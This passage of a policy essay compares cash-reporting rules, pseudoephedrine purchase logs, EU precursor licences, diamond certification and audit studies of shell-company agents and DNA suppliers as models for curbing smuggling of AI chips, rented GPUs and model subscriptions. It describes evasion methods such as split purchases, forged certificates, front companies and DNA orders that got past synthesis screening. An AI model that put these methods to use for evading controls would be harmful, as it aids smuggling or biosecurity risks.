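The other proposed rule was the closest equivalent to Form 8300 for cryptocurrency. Banks and money services businesses would have had to keep records when a customer exchanged more than $3,000 with someone who controlled their own wallet, and report such transactions above $10,000. National Law Review's *FinCEN Withdraws Proposed Unhosted Wallet and CVC Mixing Rules* points out that firms would have had to collect details about people who were not their customers. For example, an exchange whose customer sent $5,000 to a GPU host's own wallet would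 have had to record who the host was. Under the remaining rules, an exchange that knows its customer may still know nothing about the host.

### Chip dealers, GPU hosts and subscriptions

American chip dealers are already subject to the basic cash-reporting rule, and the most useful change would be getting the relevant reports to BIS quickly. This would help with small cash sales but not with the large known smuggling cases, where companies paid through banks.

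The property orders are a closer model for those cases, because they applied to companies that paid by cheque or, later, by wire. A similar rule for servers could have made Janford Realtor name its owners. It would have been less useful against Company-1, the Southeast Asian buyer in the Super Micro case, because it could have named its owners truthfully without mentioning the customers in China. The rule would also have to require companies to say on whose behalf they were buying, as Form 8300 does. BIS would have to check some of the answers, since the title insurers' reports seem to have deterred few buyers when almost nobody checked them.

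GPU hosts rarely receive banknotes, so whether Form 8300 matters to them depends on the unfinished cryptocurrency regulations. If the Treasury applied the existing thresholds to cryptocurrency, an American host might have to identify a customer whose related payments passed $10,000 within 12 months. At Akash's average November price, a customer renting eight H100s around the clock would reach $10,000 on the twentieth day. A customer renting one H100 would take about five months, and most smaller jobs would never reach it. A marketplace with many hardware owners would be harder to cover, because each owner might receive only a small part of a customer's spending, and owners abroad might not have to report.

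Model subscriptions cost too little to reach any of these thresholds. A Claude plan at $200 a month costs $2,400 a year, less than a quarter of the amount that triggers Form 8300. Each payment would also have fallen below the $250 threshold that FinCEN abandoned. An operator who buys many plans may spend much more, but across accounts in different names. A threshold low enough to cover a $200 subscription would also cover ordinary purchases such as a family's weekly groceries.

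## Registering buyers of chemical precursors

A reporting rule can cover a particular product instead of every payment above a certain sum, so it can capture even very cheap purchases without affecting purchases of other goods. American pharmacies must record nearly everyone who buys pseudoephedrine, a decongestant that criminals turn into methamphetamine, including customers who pay cash. The European Union regulates chemicals that can go into homemade bombs. Such ingredients, called precursors, have many lawful uses, as GPUs do, so governments usually try to control who buys them instead of banning them.

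### Signing for cold medicine

Oklahoma passed the first state law of this kind in 2004, and more than 30 states had followed by November 2005. Congress set minimum national requirements in 2006. *Drug Control* (2013), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, describes these requirements. Pharmacies keep the medicine behind the counter or in a locked cabinet. Customers sign a logbook and write their name, address, and the date and time of the sale. The seller checks their identity and records the product and quantity. Each customer may buy at most 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams a month across all purchases.

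The logbook records the buyer's identity and the item sold. It can't be used to trace a box of tablets after the sale, because nothing connects the box to the person who eventually opens it.

With paper logbooks, a pharmacist could not tell whether a customer had already bought the maximum at another pharmacy, and police had to visit each shop to copy its records. Many states therefore adopted the National Precursor Log Exchange (NPLEx), an electronic system that links pharmacies. It checks each sale against the customer's earlier purchases at every connected pharmacy, including those in other states, and sends the seller a notice to refuse the sale if the customer has reached the limit. Seventeen states used it in 2012, and 29 did by the time the Tennessee Comptroller (2014) reviewed it.

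In the first seven months of 2012, NPLEx blocked about 500,000 purchases, or 2.6 percent of attempts. Some of those customers may have been buying for a sick family. The medicine's manufacturers pay for the system and have an interest in showing that it works, because the main alternative is to require a prescription, which appears to reduce sales.

Blocking sales can also make investigations harder. Indiana and Tennessee used to have systems that let an excessive purchase go through and then alerted the police, who could use the offence to get a search warrant. Officers told GAO that after the two states joined NPLEx, suspects no longer exceeded the limit and became harder to identify. But NPLEx can also send alerts about people the police already suspect. One Tennessee task force received an email when a man it was watching bought pseudoephedrine, and then found that he had sold it to a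 methamphetamine producer in Mississippi.

### Buyers who each stay under the limit

NPLEx can't block a group whose members each buy a lawful amount and pass it to the same producer. Police call this smurfing. It resembles structuring cash payments, except that the organiser divides the purchases among people. A box that cost $7 or less could sell for $30 to $100, according to GAO, and the people organisers recruited included students, elderly people and the homeless.

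In 2012, Tennessee police found a group of at least eight people who had used more than 70 false IDs to buy over 664 grams in nine months. NPLEx had blocked only one of their purchases. Eight people buying the federal maximum in their own names could have obtained 648 grams in that time, so the false names may have done more to hide the buyers than to increase the total. False names also make the log less useful in court. An advisory board of police and drug officials reported that some prosecutors wanted eyewitnesses or surveillance before filing charges.

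GAO looked at Kentucky, Oklahoma and Tennessee, the three states that had tracked sales electronically the longest. Police in Kentucky reported 442 methamphetamine labs, dump sites and similar finds in 2008, the year tracking began there, and 1,758 in 2011. Reports also rose in the other two states. GAO attributes the increase partly to smurfing and to a new way of making small batches with less pseudoephedrine. Electronic tracking did not stop the increase, but GAO did not compare these states with similar ones that lacked tracking, so the number of labs might have risen even faster without it.

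### European licences and 24-hour reports

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) has applied to chemicals used in home-made explosives since February 2021. Members of the public need a licence to buy the restricted ones, and a country may choose not to issue licences. Businesses can buy them for professional use, but the seller must assess whether the stated use fits the customer's trade. A seller with reasonable grounds for doubt may refuse the sale.

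European sellers therefore have to look for orders that don't fit the buyer's business, such as a bakery ordering lasers, while BIS's general guidance lets exporters wait until they notice one.

Sellers and online marketplaces must report a transaction within 24 hours of deciding that it is suspicious, according to the European Parliament's summary. They must do so even if they refuse the sale, which is useful because a refused customer will probably try another shop. National contact points take the reports day and night. By comparison, American sellers have 15 days to file Form 8300.

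An earlier EU regulation, from 2013, allowed some sales if the shop registered them. Officials concluded that registration neither deterred criminals nor prevented them from getting the chemicals, and that companies could buy chemicals they had no professional use for. This was a policy judgement rather than a measured effect. Bomb attacks are too rare for researchers to track monthly, as they can with drug prices, so the best evidence on precursor controls comes from methamphetamine.

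### Closing two suppliers in 1995

In May 1995, the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) shut down two suppliers that appear to have provided more than half of the precursors for the country's methamphetamine. A recent law had ended a record-keeping exemption for distributors of ephedrine, a close relative of pseudoephedrine. It also let the DEA revoke a distributor's registration without proving criminal intent.

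Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, followed the methamphetamine market before and after the closures. The price tripled, and purity fell from 90 to 20 percent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55 percent. Dobkin and Nicosia found no substantial fall in property or violent crime.

They also looked at hospital admissions for marijuana, heroin and cocaine, in case the fall came from a change in how hospitals or police worked. Those admissions did not change, which makes the closures a much more likely explanation.

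The effect did not last. *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*, a 2025 review by Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, reports that the price returned to normal within four months, and that purity, admissions and arrests were close to their earlier levels within 18 months. Dobkin and Nicosia, quoted in Shostack's *It's hard to change a market*, credited the initial success to a highly concentrated supply market and warned that it might be difficult to repeat with drugs whose supply is less centralised.

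Between May and December 1995, the DEA seized over 25 metric tons of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine from three companies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. That is far more than any pharmacy sells. Under the later limit of 9 grams a month per person, about 230,000 people would have to buy the maximum for a year to collect that much.

The 2007 closure of a pharmaceutical company in Mexico had a similar effect. Admissions for methamphetamine treatment fell by 56 percent in Mexico and 48 percent in Texas. Mexico also began to require prescriptions for precursors that year and banned them in 2008, so the closure may not have caused all of the decline.

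### What registering retail buyers achieved

Giommoni and colleagues reviewed 26 studies of 37 measures. They rated both supplier closures as effective, but only 5 of 10 wholesale controls and 7 of 25 retail controls. These counts are rough because the review lists one 1995 law under both wholesale and retail. It also counts that law separately from the supplier closures of the same year, although their effects are hard to tell apart.

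The individual retail studies are more informative. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2014), in *Are supply-side drug control efforts effective?*, compared American states that had restricted sales with states that had not yet done so. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker compared Mississippi, which began to require a prescription in July 2010, with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other states chosen to resemble Mississippi before the change. Petruželka and Barták (2020), in *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market*, looked for breaks in Czech trends after a 2009 rule. The table also includes the linked pharmacy log in Queensland, Australia, which Giommoni and colleagues discuss.

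| Retail rule | Small labs found by police | Price, use or harm |
|---|---|---|
| American state restrictions, 2004 to 2006 | Fell 36 percent | No change in price, consumption or drug arrests |
| Mississippi prescription rule, 2010 | Fell 77 percent | No change in price |
| Queensland linked log, 2005 | Rose once 90 percent of pharmacies had joined | Treatment admissions rose for two months |
| Czech retail limits, 2009 | Not studied | No fall in arrests or poisonings |

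The American rules reduced the number of labs, although another study of Mississippi put the fall at 50 percent rather than 77. This was worthwhile in itself because labs burn down and poison people. Police reported more than 21,000 affected children between 2002 and 2011. But users could evidently still get the drug at about the same price.

The Queensland result is harder to interpret. A linked log may help police find labs, so a rise in discoveries could mean that the log was working, that more people were making the drug, or both.

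Imports explain much of the American result. Freylejer and Orr (2023), one of the studies in the review, estimate that the state laws more than doubled the cost of making methamphetamine in the United States. Buyers switched to Mexican supplies, and in the areas farthest from the border, the share of imports rose from about 40 percent to between 60 and 75 percent. The switch offset 62 to 83 percent of the price increase that the laws would otherwise have caused.

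Foreign producers also stopped depending on pseudoephedrine. By 2010, most methamphetamine in the United States came from a process that does not need it, so pharmacy logs could not have affected that supply. Between 2007 and 2015, the price of a pure gram fell from $152 to $66, according to *Methamphetamine Use and Emergency Department Utilization*. In the Czech Republic, Petruželka and Barták found that organised criminals and foreigners became more involved in the trade after the controls, and suggest that producers obtained precursors from neighbouring countries with looser rules.

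The DEA caused the 1995 shortage by removing two companies that sold precursors by the ton, so the 1995 results don't support registering buyers. Registration of people who buy by the gram closed many small labs but had little effect on the supply of the drug.

### Servers and rented GPUs

AI servers have far fewer sellers than cold medicine and cost far more. If Lenovo, Super Micro and their competitors shared a log of orders, staff could examine each large order, which nobody can do with tens of millions of boxes of tablets. Recruiting buyers is also harder, because a smurf needs an ID and $7, while a front company needs a bank account, a plausible business and a data centre that will pass an inspection. But the profit that prosecutors calculated in the Keelung case would pay for a lot of preparation.

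Linked records could help most with rented GPUs. The November 2026 rule leaves the same gap between unrelated data centres that paper logbooks left between pharmacies. A shared record could show the total one company rents from all of them, provided it matched customers by their ultimate parent company. If it matched only the names on the contracts, three subsidiaries of one company would be counted as separate customers.

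The 1995 closures are a better guide to what happens when the government cuts off a large diverter. If a few buyers as large as Company-1 in the Super Micro case handle most of the smuggled chips, removing them could cause a real shortage. Smugglers would then look for replacements, as methamphetamine producers did, and nobody knows how long it would take to find them.

Methamphetamine users consume the drug within days, so they soon notice when supplies stop, whereas a data centre can run its existing GPUs for years without buying new ones. But even an 18-month delay in getting new chips might matter a great deal to a laboratory trying to keep up with its competitors.

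Chinese buyers of AI chips have fewer alternatives than American methamphetamine users had. Huawei is the closest equivalent to the Mexican producers, but the high profits from smuggling Nvidia's chips suggest that many buyers don't yet see Huawei's as a full substitute. If that changes, a log of Nvidia customers won't cover buyers who switch to Huawei, just as a log of pseudoephedrine buyers didn't cover users who switched to Mexican methamphetamine.

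### Subscriptions

Access to Claude is much more like the retail case, because accounts are cheap and intermediaries can easily recruit people to open them. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google shared a list of everyone whose identity they had checked, they could spot an ID used for dozens of accounts. But an Indonesian recruited to open one account at each company would look like any other customer, just as a smurf who buys one box does. A leak of the list could also expose the identity details of millions of honest users.

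Unlike a pharmacist, Anthropic can also judge customers by how they use the product. The experience of Indiana and Tennessee suggests that watching a suspicious account for a while before closing it might reveal others run by the same operator. But waiting also gives that operator more of the access Anthropic is trying to deny, so waiting makes more sense for an account that seems to belong to a large network than for one shared by a few programmers.

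## Certifying rough diamonds

A diamond certificate records where the stones came from, whereas a pharmacy log records who bought the medicine. Under the Kimberley Process, governments have certified exports of rough (uncut and unpolished) diamonds since January 2003. They set it up after diamonds helped pay for civil wars in Angola, Sierra Leone and Liberia. It now has 60 participants representing 86 countries, with the European Union counted as one participant, according to Asianet Newsable's *Kimberley Process Plenary Meeting Concludes with Key Institutional Decisions* (2026).

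The members agreed on the rules at Interlaken in November 2002. Under the *Kimberley Process Certification Scheme* (2008), every export needs a certificate and a tamper-resistant container, and members may not trade rough diamonds with non-members. Members publish export and import figures every quarter and production figures every six months, so anyone can look for anomalies.

### One stone's journey

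Suppose a digger in Sierra Leone finds a diamond in a riverbed and sells it to a local dealer. The dealer sells it to an exporter, who ships it to Antwerp.

A seller can lie about a rough diamond's origin at the first sale, because the dealer has only the seller's word that it came from a local riverbed and not from a rebel-held mine across the border. The scheme recommends that governments license diggers and dealers, and that dealers record their clients and the value of each sale daily and keep those records for five years. It also encourages members to route cash purchases through banks. These steps create identity and payment records, but they don't show where the stone was dug up.

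At the export office, officials verify the source, pack the stones and issue a numbered certificate, according to the Responsible Jewellery Council. They have to rely largely on the exporter's declaration and the dealer's records. If those are false, the stone gets a genuine certificate that states a false origin. A bribed official could also knowingly certify a false origin.

A smuggler can forge the certificate instead of going to the office. The World Diamond Council, the industry's trade body, says governments designed their own certificate formats, so a customs officer may have to recognise dozens of them. The Kimberley Process has warned that traders were shown fake certificates from the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

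In Antwerp, officials should check the seals, open the parcel and compare its contents with the certificate and with an email from the exporting authority. They then confirm receipt. These checks work well for catching a forgery or a parcel that someone opened on the way, but the officials can't correct a mistake made at the riverbed.

A stone's origin can also become unclear later, when a trader combines stones from several countries and re-exports them under a "mixed origin" certificate, which traditionally did not have to name the countries. The scheme no longer covers a stone once a factory has polished it.

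Smugglers can also choose which border to cross. Suppose 59 export offices each catch 90 percent of false origins and one catches only 10 percent. The average detection rate is about 89 percent, but a smuggler who can carry stones to the worst office has only a 10 percent chance of being caught.

### How many conflict diamonds are left?

The Kimberley Process claims that conflict diamonds now make up less than 0.1 percent of world production, according to Hindustan Times' *India to take charge of UN-backed Kimberley Process on January 1* (2025). The Process also points to progress in Sierra Leone, Angola, Liberia and other countries where diamonds once funded wars.

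To measure a fall, we would need a reliable figure for the share before 2003. Governments had no common certificates or statistics then, and smugglers had good reason to keep their stones out of the records, so any starting figure is a guess. The wars in Angola and Sierra Leone also ended in 2002, before the scheme began, so rebels there would have sold fewer diamonds even without it.

The 0.1 percent figure also depends on a narrow definition. Under the scheme, a diamond is a conflict diamond only if rebels or their allies use it to finance a war against a legitimate government, so stones from a mine where soldiers beat the workers don't count.

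Members produce about 99.8 percent of the world's rough diamonds. This figure shows how much of the industry the scheme covers, but not how many certificates are true. The Indian Express' *What are ‘blood diamonds’ and why does the Kimberley Process matter?* (2026) misreads it to mean that participants "actively prevent 99.8% of the worldwide trade".

### Comparing trade figures

If one country reports sending 500,000 carats to Belgium and Belgium reports receiving 600,000, someone should look into the difference. It may be innocent, since a parcel can leave in December and arrive in January, and two officials can value the same stones differently. Exports that far exceed what a country mines and imports are harder to explain.

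A stone smuggled into the country before its first certified export won't cause a mismatch between the exporter's and importer's figures. It may show up as an implausible rise in production, but only if the government's production figures are good enough. All participants submitted their statistics for 2025, according to Asianet Newsable. Submission is a basic requirement and doesn't guarantee that the figures agree.

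The EU's sanctions on Russia provide a clearer example of trade data exposing diversion. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/506* (2026) compares trade in sensitive goods, such as microelectronics and machine tools, before and after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In the first ten months of 2025, Kyrgyzstan's imports of these goods from the EU were almost 800 percent higher than before the war, and its exports of them to Russia were 1,200 percent higher. The figures identified the route but not the companies using it, and the Council responded by restricting sales of two kinds of equipment to Kyrgyzstan.

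### Marange and the definition

Zimbabwe's army seized the Marange diamond fields in 2008 and killed around 200 miners, according to Global Witness, a campaign group that had helped to establish the Kimberley Process. In November 2011, Kimberley Process members let Zimbabwe export Marange diamonds. Global Witness' *Kimberley Process lets Zimbabwe off the hook (again)* (2011), a joint statement with three other groups, complained that the members had given up their main leverage before Zimbabwe had carried out the reforms it had promised.

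Global Witness left the scheme the following month. It also accused the members of failing to deal with conflict diamonds from Côte d'Ivoire and with years of blatant rule-breaking by Venezuela. It called the scheme an accomplice to "diamond laundering", in which traders mix illicit stones with legitimate ones.

The scheme failed in different ways in Zimbabwe and Venezuela. A certificate for a Marange stone could be accurate, because the stone came from Zimbabwe and no rebels were involved. Better tracing would not have helped unless the members had also agreed to exclude diamonds linked to violence by a government. In Venezuela's case, according to Global Witness, the rules were adequate but the members would not enforce them.

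Enforcement is difficult because members decide by consensus. They can send a review mission to a country suspected of serious violations, but only with that country's consent, and they are supposed to keep compliance discussions confidential.

The consensus rule has also blocked changes to the definition of conflict diamonds. In November 2025 members considered a draft that would have added serious human rights abuses, forced labour and systemic violence by states or private actors, according to Jewellery Monthly's *Kimberley Process Urged to Adopt Expanded Definition of Conflict Diamonds* (2025). The World Diamond Council and all of Africa's diamond producers supported the draft. The old definition was still in use in May 2026, and the four decisions announced after the December 2026 meeting in New Delhi concerned funding, the budget and the scheme's leadership.

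Russia's war in Ukraine has made it harder for members to agree. In 2023 Ukraine asked them to examine whether Russian diamonds were funding the invasion. Russia and several allies objected, and the annual meeting ended without a joint statement for the first time, according to TRT World's *Kimberley process*.

### Why governments keep it

Defenders concede that the scheme has faults. When Global Witness left, the World Diamond Council's president, Eli Izhakoff, replied that the system needed constant review but that critics could not contribute from outside, according to Mines and Communities' *Campaign Group pulls out of 'failing' Blood Diamonds scheme* (2011). IANS's *World's largest importer of uncut diamonds* (2026) reports that India's UN ambassador, P Harish, argued in November 2026 that the scheme had curbed the trade in conflict diamonds while keeping lawful trade open, and warned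 against standards that burden developing countries.

Harish's warning is worth taking seriously. The World Diamond Council estimates that there are 1.5 million small-scale diamond miners, and many could not afford expensive tracing technology. If buyers required it, honest small-scale miners might lose their customers to large mines.

The scheme also gives customs officers a simple legal test. They can stop a parcel that has no certificate without proving where the stones came from, so rebels need a corrupt official, a forger or a smuggling route. This probably raises their costs, though nobody can say by how much. And a stricter scheme might lose members. Producers that left could sell outside it, and the remaining members' certificates would be more reliable but cover a smaller share of the world's diamonds.

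### Tracing Russian diamonds

The Kimberley definition allows Russian diamonds, but the G7 countries wanted to exclude them. From January 2024 the EU banned diamonds imported directly from Russia, and from March it also banned larger Russian stones polished elsewhere. Kimberley certificates were not enough to enforce these bans, because Russian stones could be hidden in a parcel certified as mixed origin.

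The March 2024 edition of the European Commission's *Restrictions on Diamonds* (2023) describes the original plan. Producers would register rough stones on tracing platforms, officials in Antwerp would inspect them, and a blockchain ledger would hold a certificate for each verified import. The certificates would follow the stones through polishing. The table compares the first deadlines with what happened.

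| Measure | First deadline | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU certificate for rough stones of 0.5 carats or more | September 2024 | Mandatory since March 2025 |
| EU tracing of polished stones of 0.5 carats or more | September 2024 | Importer's signed statement, mandatory since April 2026 |
| EU ban on jewellery made elsewhere with Russian diamonds | September 2024 | Postponed, with no date set by December 2025 |
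| End of US waiver for stones that left Russia before the 2024 bans | September 2025 | Extended to September 2027 |

The US dates come from Diamond World's *US extends deadline for Russian diamond import ban by one year* and IDEX Online's *US Extends Russian Diamond Import Waiver to 2027*.

Since March 2025, a mixed-origin certificate for rough diamonds has had to name every country where the stones were mined, unless the EU had already certified the stones or an exemption for old stock applied. Antwerp already handled 99.99 percent of the EU's rough imports, so one office there can inspect nearly all of them. A careless export office in another country therefore matters less, although the inspectors still depend partly on its paperwork.

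For polished stones, the EU settled for much less. The European Commission's *Restrictions on Diamonds* (2025) attributes the change to a "lack of coherence" between countries' evidence requirements. Importers now sign a statement that their diamonds are not Russian and that they took reasonable steps to check. They must have evidence ready for spot checks, according to the trade magazine JCK. But the *Quick step-by-step plan* from AWDC, Antwerp's diamond trade body, describes this as a duty to make an effort, not to guarantee the result. The statement is supposed to be an interim step towards digital tracing, for which the EU had yet to set a date, according to IDEX Online.

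Russia's finance ministry calls the G7 effort a failure, according to RBC's *Минфин заявил о провале инициативы G7 по сертификации алмазов* (2026). The ministry is not neutral, but the missed deadlines lend its claim some support. Russian diamond exports fell by only 2 percent in carats in 2025, according to Kommersant's *Минфин ожидает подорожания бриллиантов в странах G7* (2026). This suggests that most of the stones still found buyers somewhere, but it doesn't prove the ban failed, because the ban aimed to cut Russia's revenue and the figure covers neither prices nor the ban's first year.

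### Certifying the data centre

A certificate for each shipment of AI chips would have the same weakness as one for rough diamonds. Greg Lui's 27 servers allegedly reached Kuala Lumpur before going on to China. Malaysian officials could have honestly certified their arrival, but the certificate would have been out of date within weeks. If every importing country issued its own certificates, smugglers would also look for the least careful office, as they already do for companies willing to sign false end-user papers.

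Chips are easier to follow than diamonds in several ways. Polishing changes a diamond's weight and shape, but a chip keeps its serial number and, in modern GPUs, a cryptographic key that a registry could use. Individuals can dig diamonds from riverbeds with hand tools, while nearly all the best AI chips come from a handful of companies. A diamond can keep its value in a safe for decades, but a GPU earns nothing without power and cooling, and data centres regularly have to replace failed ones.

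These differences make it more practical to certify the places that hold chips and the dealers that sell them. A certified data centre would keep a list of its chips, account for any that left and accept unannounced inspections. Inspectors could compare its electricity use with the number of servers it claimed to run. This check could have exposed Company-1, whose supposed servers were sitting in a warehouse. BIS could build on the similar records it already requires from data centres in its special approval programme.

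A certified reseller could sell restricted chips only to certified data centres or other certified resellers, and would report each sale. It could also be required to take payment from the named buyer or record why somebody else paid. This rule would adapt the Kimberley recommendation on bank payments and make it compulsory. Under it, ALX would have had to record why none of its named recipients paid for the goods.

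Losing certification would be a stronger threat to a data centre than losing one shipment, because it needs replacement chips and, every few years, a new generation of them. A seller can refuse to supply these long after the original sale, whereas an Antwerp official has no control over a diamond that has already left the building.

But the Keelung case suggests that an approved list can encourage the diversion it is meant to discourage. Feihu allegedly accepted Chinese buyers because it feared losing its place on Nvidia's list if it backed out of its order.

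Nvidia also profits when an approved company buys more chips, so BIS or an independent auditor would be a better certifier. A company should be able to cancel an order without losing its status. The certifier would need the power to inspect a company without its consent and to suspend it without asking every other member. The Kimberley Process lacked these powers, which benefited Venezuela and Zimbabwe. The United States could impose these terms more easily than the Kimberley members could because it controls the export licences, though other governments may resent American inspectors in their data centres.

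Certification would also be expensive for a university or a small dealer that buys one server. BIS could exempt small purchases, but smugglers would then have a reason to split their orders. A certified data centre could still rent its chips to a laboratory in China, so inspectors would have to check its customer records as well as its machines.

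## Testing whether sellers check their buyers

Researchers can use an audit study to test whether sellers identify their customers in practice, as a rule may require or a certified data centre may promise. They pose as customers, write to sellers, vary what they reveal about themselves, and count how many sellers ask for identification.

The usual alternatives to testing sellers are to read a country's laws or count its prosecutions. But sellers may not follow the laws, and prosecutions cover only the cases that investigators found, as with the smuggled chips.

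### Asking for an anonymous company

Company-formation agents register companies for a fee. Many of these companies are shell companies, which are usually legal. More than 180 countries have accepted an international rule that authorities must be able to find a company's beneficial owner. In practice, that usually depends on whether the agent kept a copy of the owner's identity document.

In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether agents who set up shell companies ask customers for identity documents. They sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 agents in 182 countries, posing as 21 invented consultants who wanted to limit their taxes and legal liability and keep their business confidential. In nearly all of the emails, the consultants asked which identity documents the agent needed. The researchers reported the results in 2012 and published a book on the experiment in 2014.

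The researchers wrote 12 versions of the email and assigned them to agents at random. In the control version, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway. In another, he came from a country known for corruption, such as Uzbekistan, and worked in government procurement. In a third, he came from a country such as Yemen and advised Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia, which international guidelines treat as a sign of possible terrorist financing. Other versions cited the rules, mentioned penalties or offered extra money for confidentiality. Because the assignment was random, a clear difference in responses between versions is probably due to the wording.

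Agents counted as fully compliant if they asked for a certified copy of a photo ID, such as a passport page stamped by a notary. In 48 percent of the replies, agents offered a company without asking for certified ID, including 22 percent in which they asked for no identification at all. The remaining replies were split about evenly between requests for certified ID and refusals.

Agents in developed countries were less strict about ID than agents in tax havens. On average, a customer would have had to approach about eight agents in a developed country to get one offer of a company without showing any ID, compared with about 25 in a tax haven. Only 10 of the 1,722 agents in a separate American sample asked for certified ID.

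In *Anonymous shell companies*, Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017) compared the country groups in a related analysis of 2,161 emails. The percentages below are based on all emails, including unanswered ones.

| Agent's location | Asked for certified photo ID | Asked for no photo ID |
|---|---|---|
| Tax havens | 36.5% | 4.8% |
| Rich countries (OECD members) | 13.3% | 13.1% |
| Developing countries | 9.6% | 7.9% |

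The tax havens did best on both measures, possibly because years of pressure from richer countries had made them afraid of being blacklisted. Agents in developing countries made fewer offers without ID than agents in rich countries, but they also asked for certified ID less often, so the two groups are harder to rank.

Allred and colleagues also compared the agents' behaviour with the grades international evaluators had given each country's rules. The grades for ownership transparency explained less than 4 percent of the variation in what agents did, so a government relying on them would have learned very little about how agents behaved.

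### Did suspicious customers get more questions?

Agents are supposed to check risky customers more carefully. The table shows the responses to four versions of the email outside the main American sample, as percentages of the emails sent.

| Customer | No reply | Refusal | Certified ID | Uncertified ID | No ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 44.9 | 11.1 | 18.9 | 16.5 | 8.7 |
| Corruption risk | 53.6 | 8.4 | 15.2 | 14.0 | 8.9 |
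| Terrorism risk | 58.1 | 10.1 | 15.3 | 11.1 | 5.4 |
| Offered extra money | 49.9 | 12.3 | 14.2 | 17.6 | 6.0 |

Agents were more likely to ignore the risky customers, but those who answered a corruption-risk email asked for certified ID almost as often as those who answered the control email (about 33 percent compared with 34 percent).

Findley and colleagues conclude that a significant proportion of agents can be bribed, but the evidence for this is mixed. Agents offered extra money asked for certified ID less often. They were also less likely to offer service without requiring any ID, although that difference could be due to chance.

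In the United States, when the email said that the IRS enforced disclosure rules, offers without ID fell from 11.1 to 7.6 percent of emails. Elsewhere, a warning about penalties from the international body behind the rules made no clear difference. Agents may take a tax office that can audit them more seriously than an international body they may never have heard of. In a later survey, about 70 percent of firms did not know the international standards.

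### What a reply proves

The researchers ended the correspondence once they knew which documents an agent wanted, so an agent who offered a company without ID might in principle have asked for a passport before completing the sale. Sharman had checked this in an earlier study by following 45 firms to the last step before buying, and none changed its demands. He then bought three companies in his own name.

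Silence is harder to interpret, because an agent may ignore an email that looks suspicious or ignore it for unrelated reasons. The researchers sent everyone who had not replied a harmless follow-up, asking only whether the firm was still in business and helping customers. More than 90 percent ignored that too, so most of the silence had nothing to do with risk. But the terrorism email went unanswered 13 percentage points more often than the control, and because the emails were randomly assigned, those extra silences were probably a form of screening.

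The share of sellers who ask for ID likely overstates the share who would stop a determined liar. An agent who asks for a passport copy may accept a forged one, and the study sent no forgeries to test this. Even a genuine passport would not show that its owner was acting for someone else, as the Indonesians who opened Claude accounts were.

Allred and colleagues found the agents mainly through internet searches, because nobody keeps a complete list, and wrote to them only in English. They expect the agents they missed to be less compliant, since authorities pay less attention to low-profile firms. That is plausible, but the study can't confirm it.

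### Ten years later

The team repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 emails. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that requests for certified ID fell from 9.7 to 5.6 percent of emails, while offers without ID rose from 8.7 to 10 percent. The team calls its conclusions tentative because the two groups of agents differed, as some firms had closed and a more thorough search had found others. The results don't show an improvement after a decade of new rules on company ownership.

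One of those reforms was the public ownership register. When the researchers wrote, people could add entries to the British company register without providing proof, and one entry listed a Mr Jesus Christ living in "Heaven".

Banks work under stricter KYC rules than most company agents, but they did not respond to risk much better. For *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) formed real shell companies and asked banks around the world for accounts. Some companies looked like risks for corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion, and others looked harmless. The banks barely distinguished between them, if at all. They also paid little attention to how much money the customer offered to bring, which suggests staff were following a routine instead of weighing profit against risk.

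### Ordering pieces of a dangerous virus

In the shell-company study, agents had to judge only the customer. Companies that make DNA to order also have to judge the product, because a few sequences could help someone make a dangerous virus or toxin.

In *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening*, Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026) ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed about 50 million people, from 38 suppliers. They also ordered fragments of the gene for ricin, a poison, from some of these suppliers. They disguised the first orders lightly enough that a supplier following the US government's voluntary guidance should have detected them. The guidance then advised suppliers to confirm with the customer's institution that the research was legitimate.

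The customer used a pseudonym, had no publications in molecular biology and gave the office address of a nonprofit with no laboratory. The team had the FBI's approval, as Esvelt (2024) told a Senate committee.

Thirty-six of the 38 suppliers shipped influenza fragments. Only one of the 36 asked for proof that a third party had authorised the work. It did so because it had detected ricin, and it sent the influenza fragments without comment.

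The researchers later retested eight American suppliers, expecting that law-enforcement officers had by then spoken to all of them. This time they did not disguise the fragments. All eight suppliers shipped them without checking the customer's identity. None of the eight belonged to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members have agreed to screen their orders.

Several consortium members told the researchers that they had detected the sequences in the first test. They shipped the fragments because each was harmless by itself and legal to sell. A supplier also could not see what the customer had ordered elsewhere, a problem American pharmacies had before they linked their logs. The companies added that if they held up legal orders to ask questions, customers would go to a less careful competitor.

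Given this reply, some of the 36 suppliers that shipped fragments may have noticed what they were selling, and Edison and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't show how many failed to notice. The result is still good evidence that voluntary screening did not keep the fragments from an unverified customer.

### Checking the order and checking the customer

*Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* distinguishes sequence screening, which examines what is ordered, from legitimacy screening, which examines the buyer. Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that suppliers commonly screen the sequence first and the buyer only if the sequence worries them. A supplier that misses a dangerous sequence may therefore never look closely at the customer.

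An audit has to vary both the customer and the order to find out which check fails. *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes such a test, which the Engineering Biology Research Consortium planned for 2024 and 2025, with different kinds of customers and sequences of different risk. If suppliers questioned an unknown customer about a dangerous sequence but not a harmless one, their order check would be working. If they then accepted weak answers, their customer check would be failing.

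Chip sellers can learn much less from an order than DNA suppliers can. An H100 is the same whether it goes to a hospital or a weapons laboratory, so apart from the quantity and delivery address, sellers have to judge the customer. Anthropic's position is closer to a DNA supplier's because it has usage logs.

### From voluntary guidance to certified suppliers

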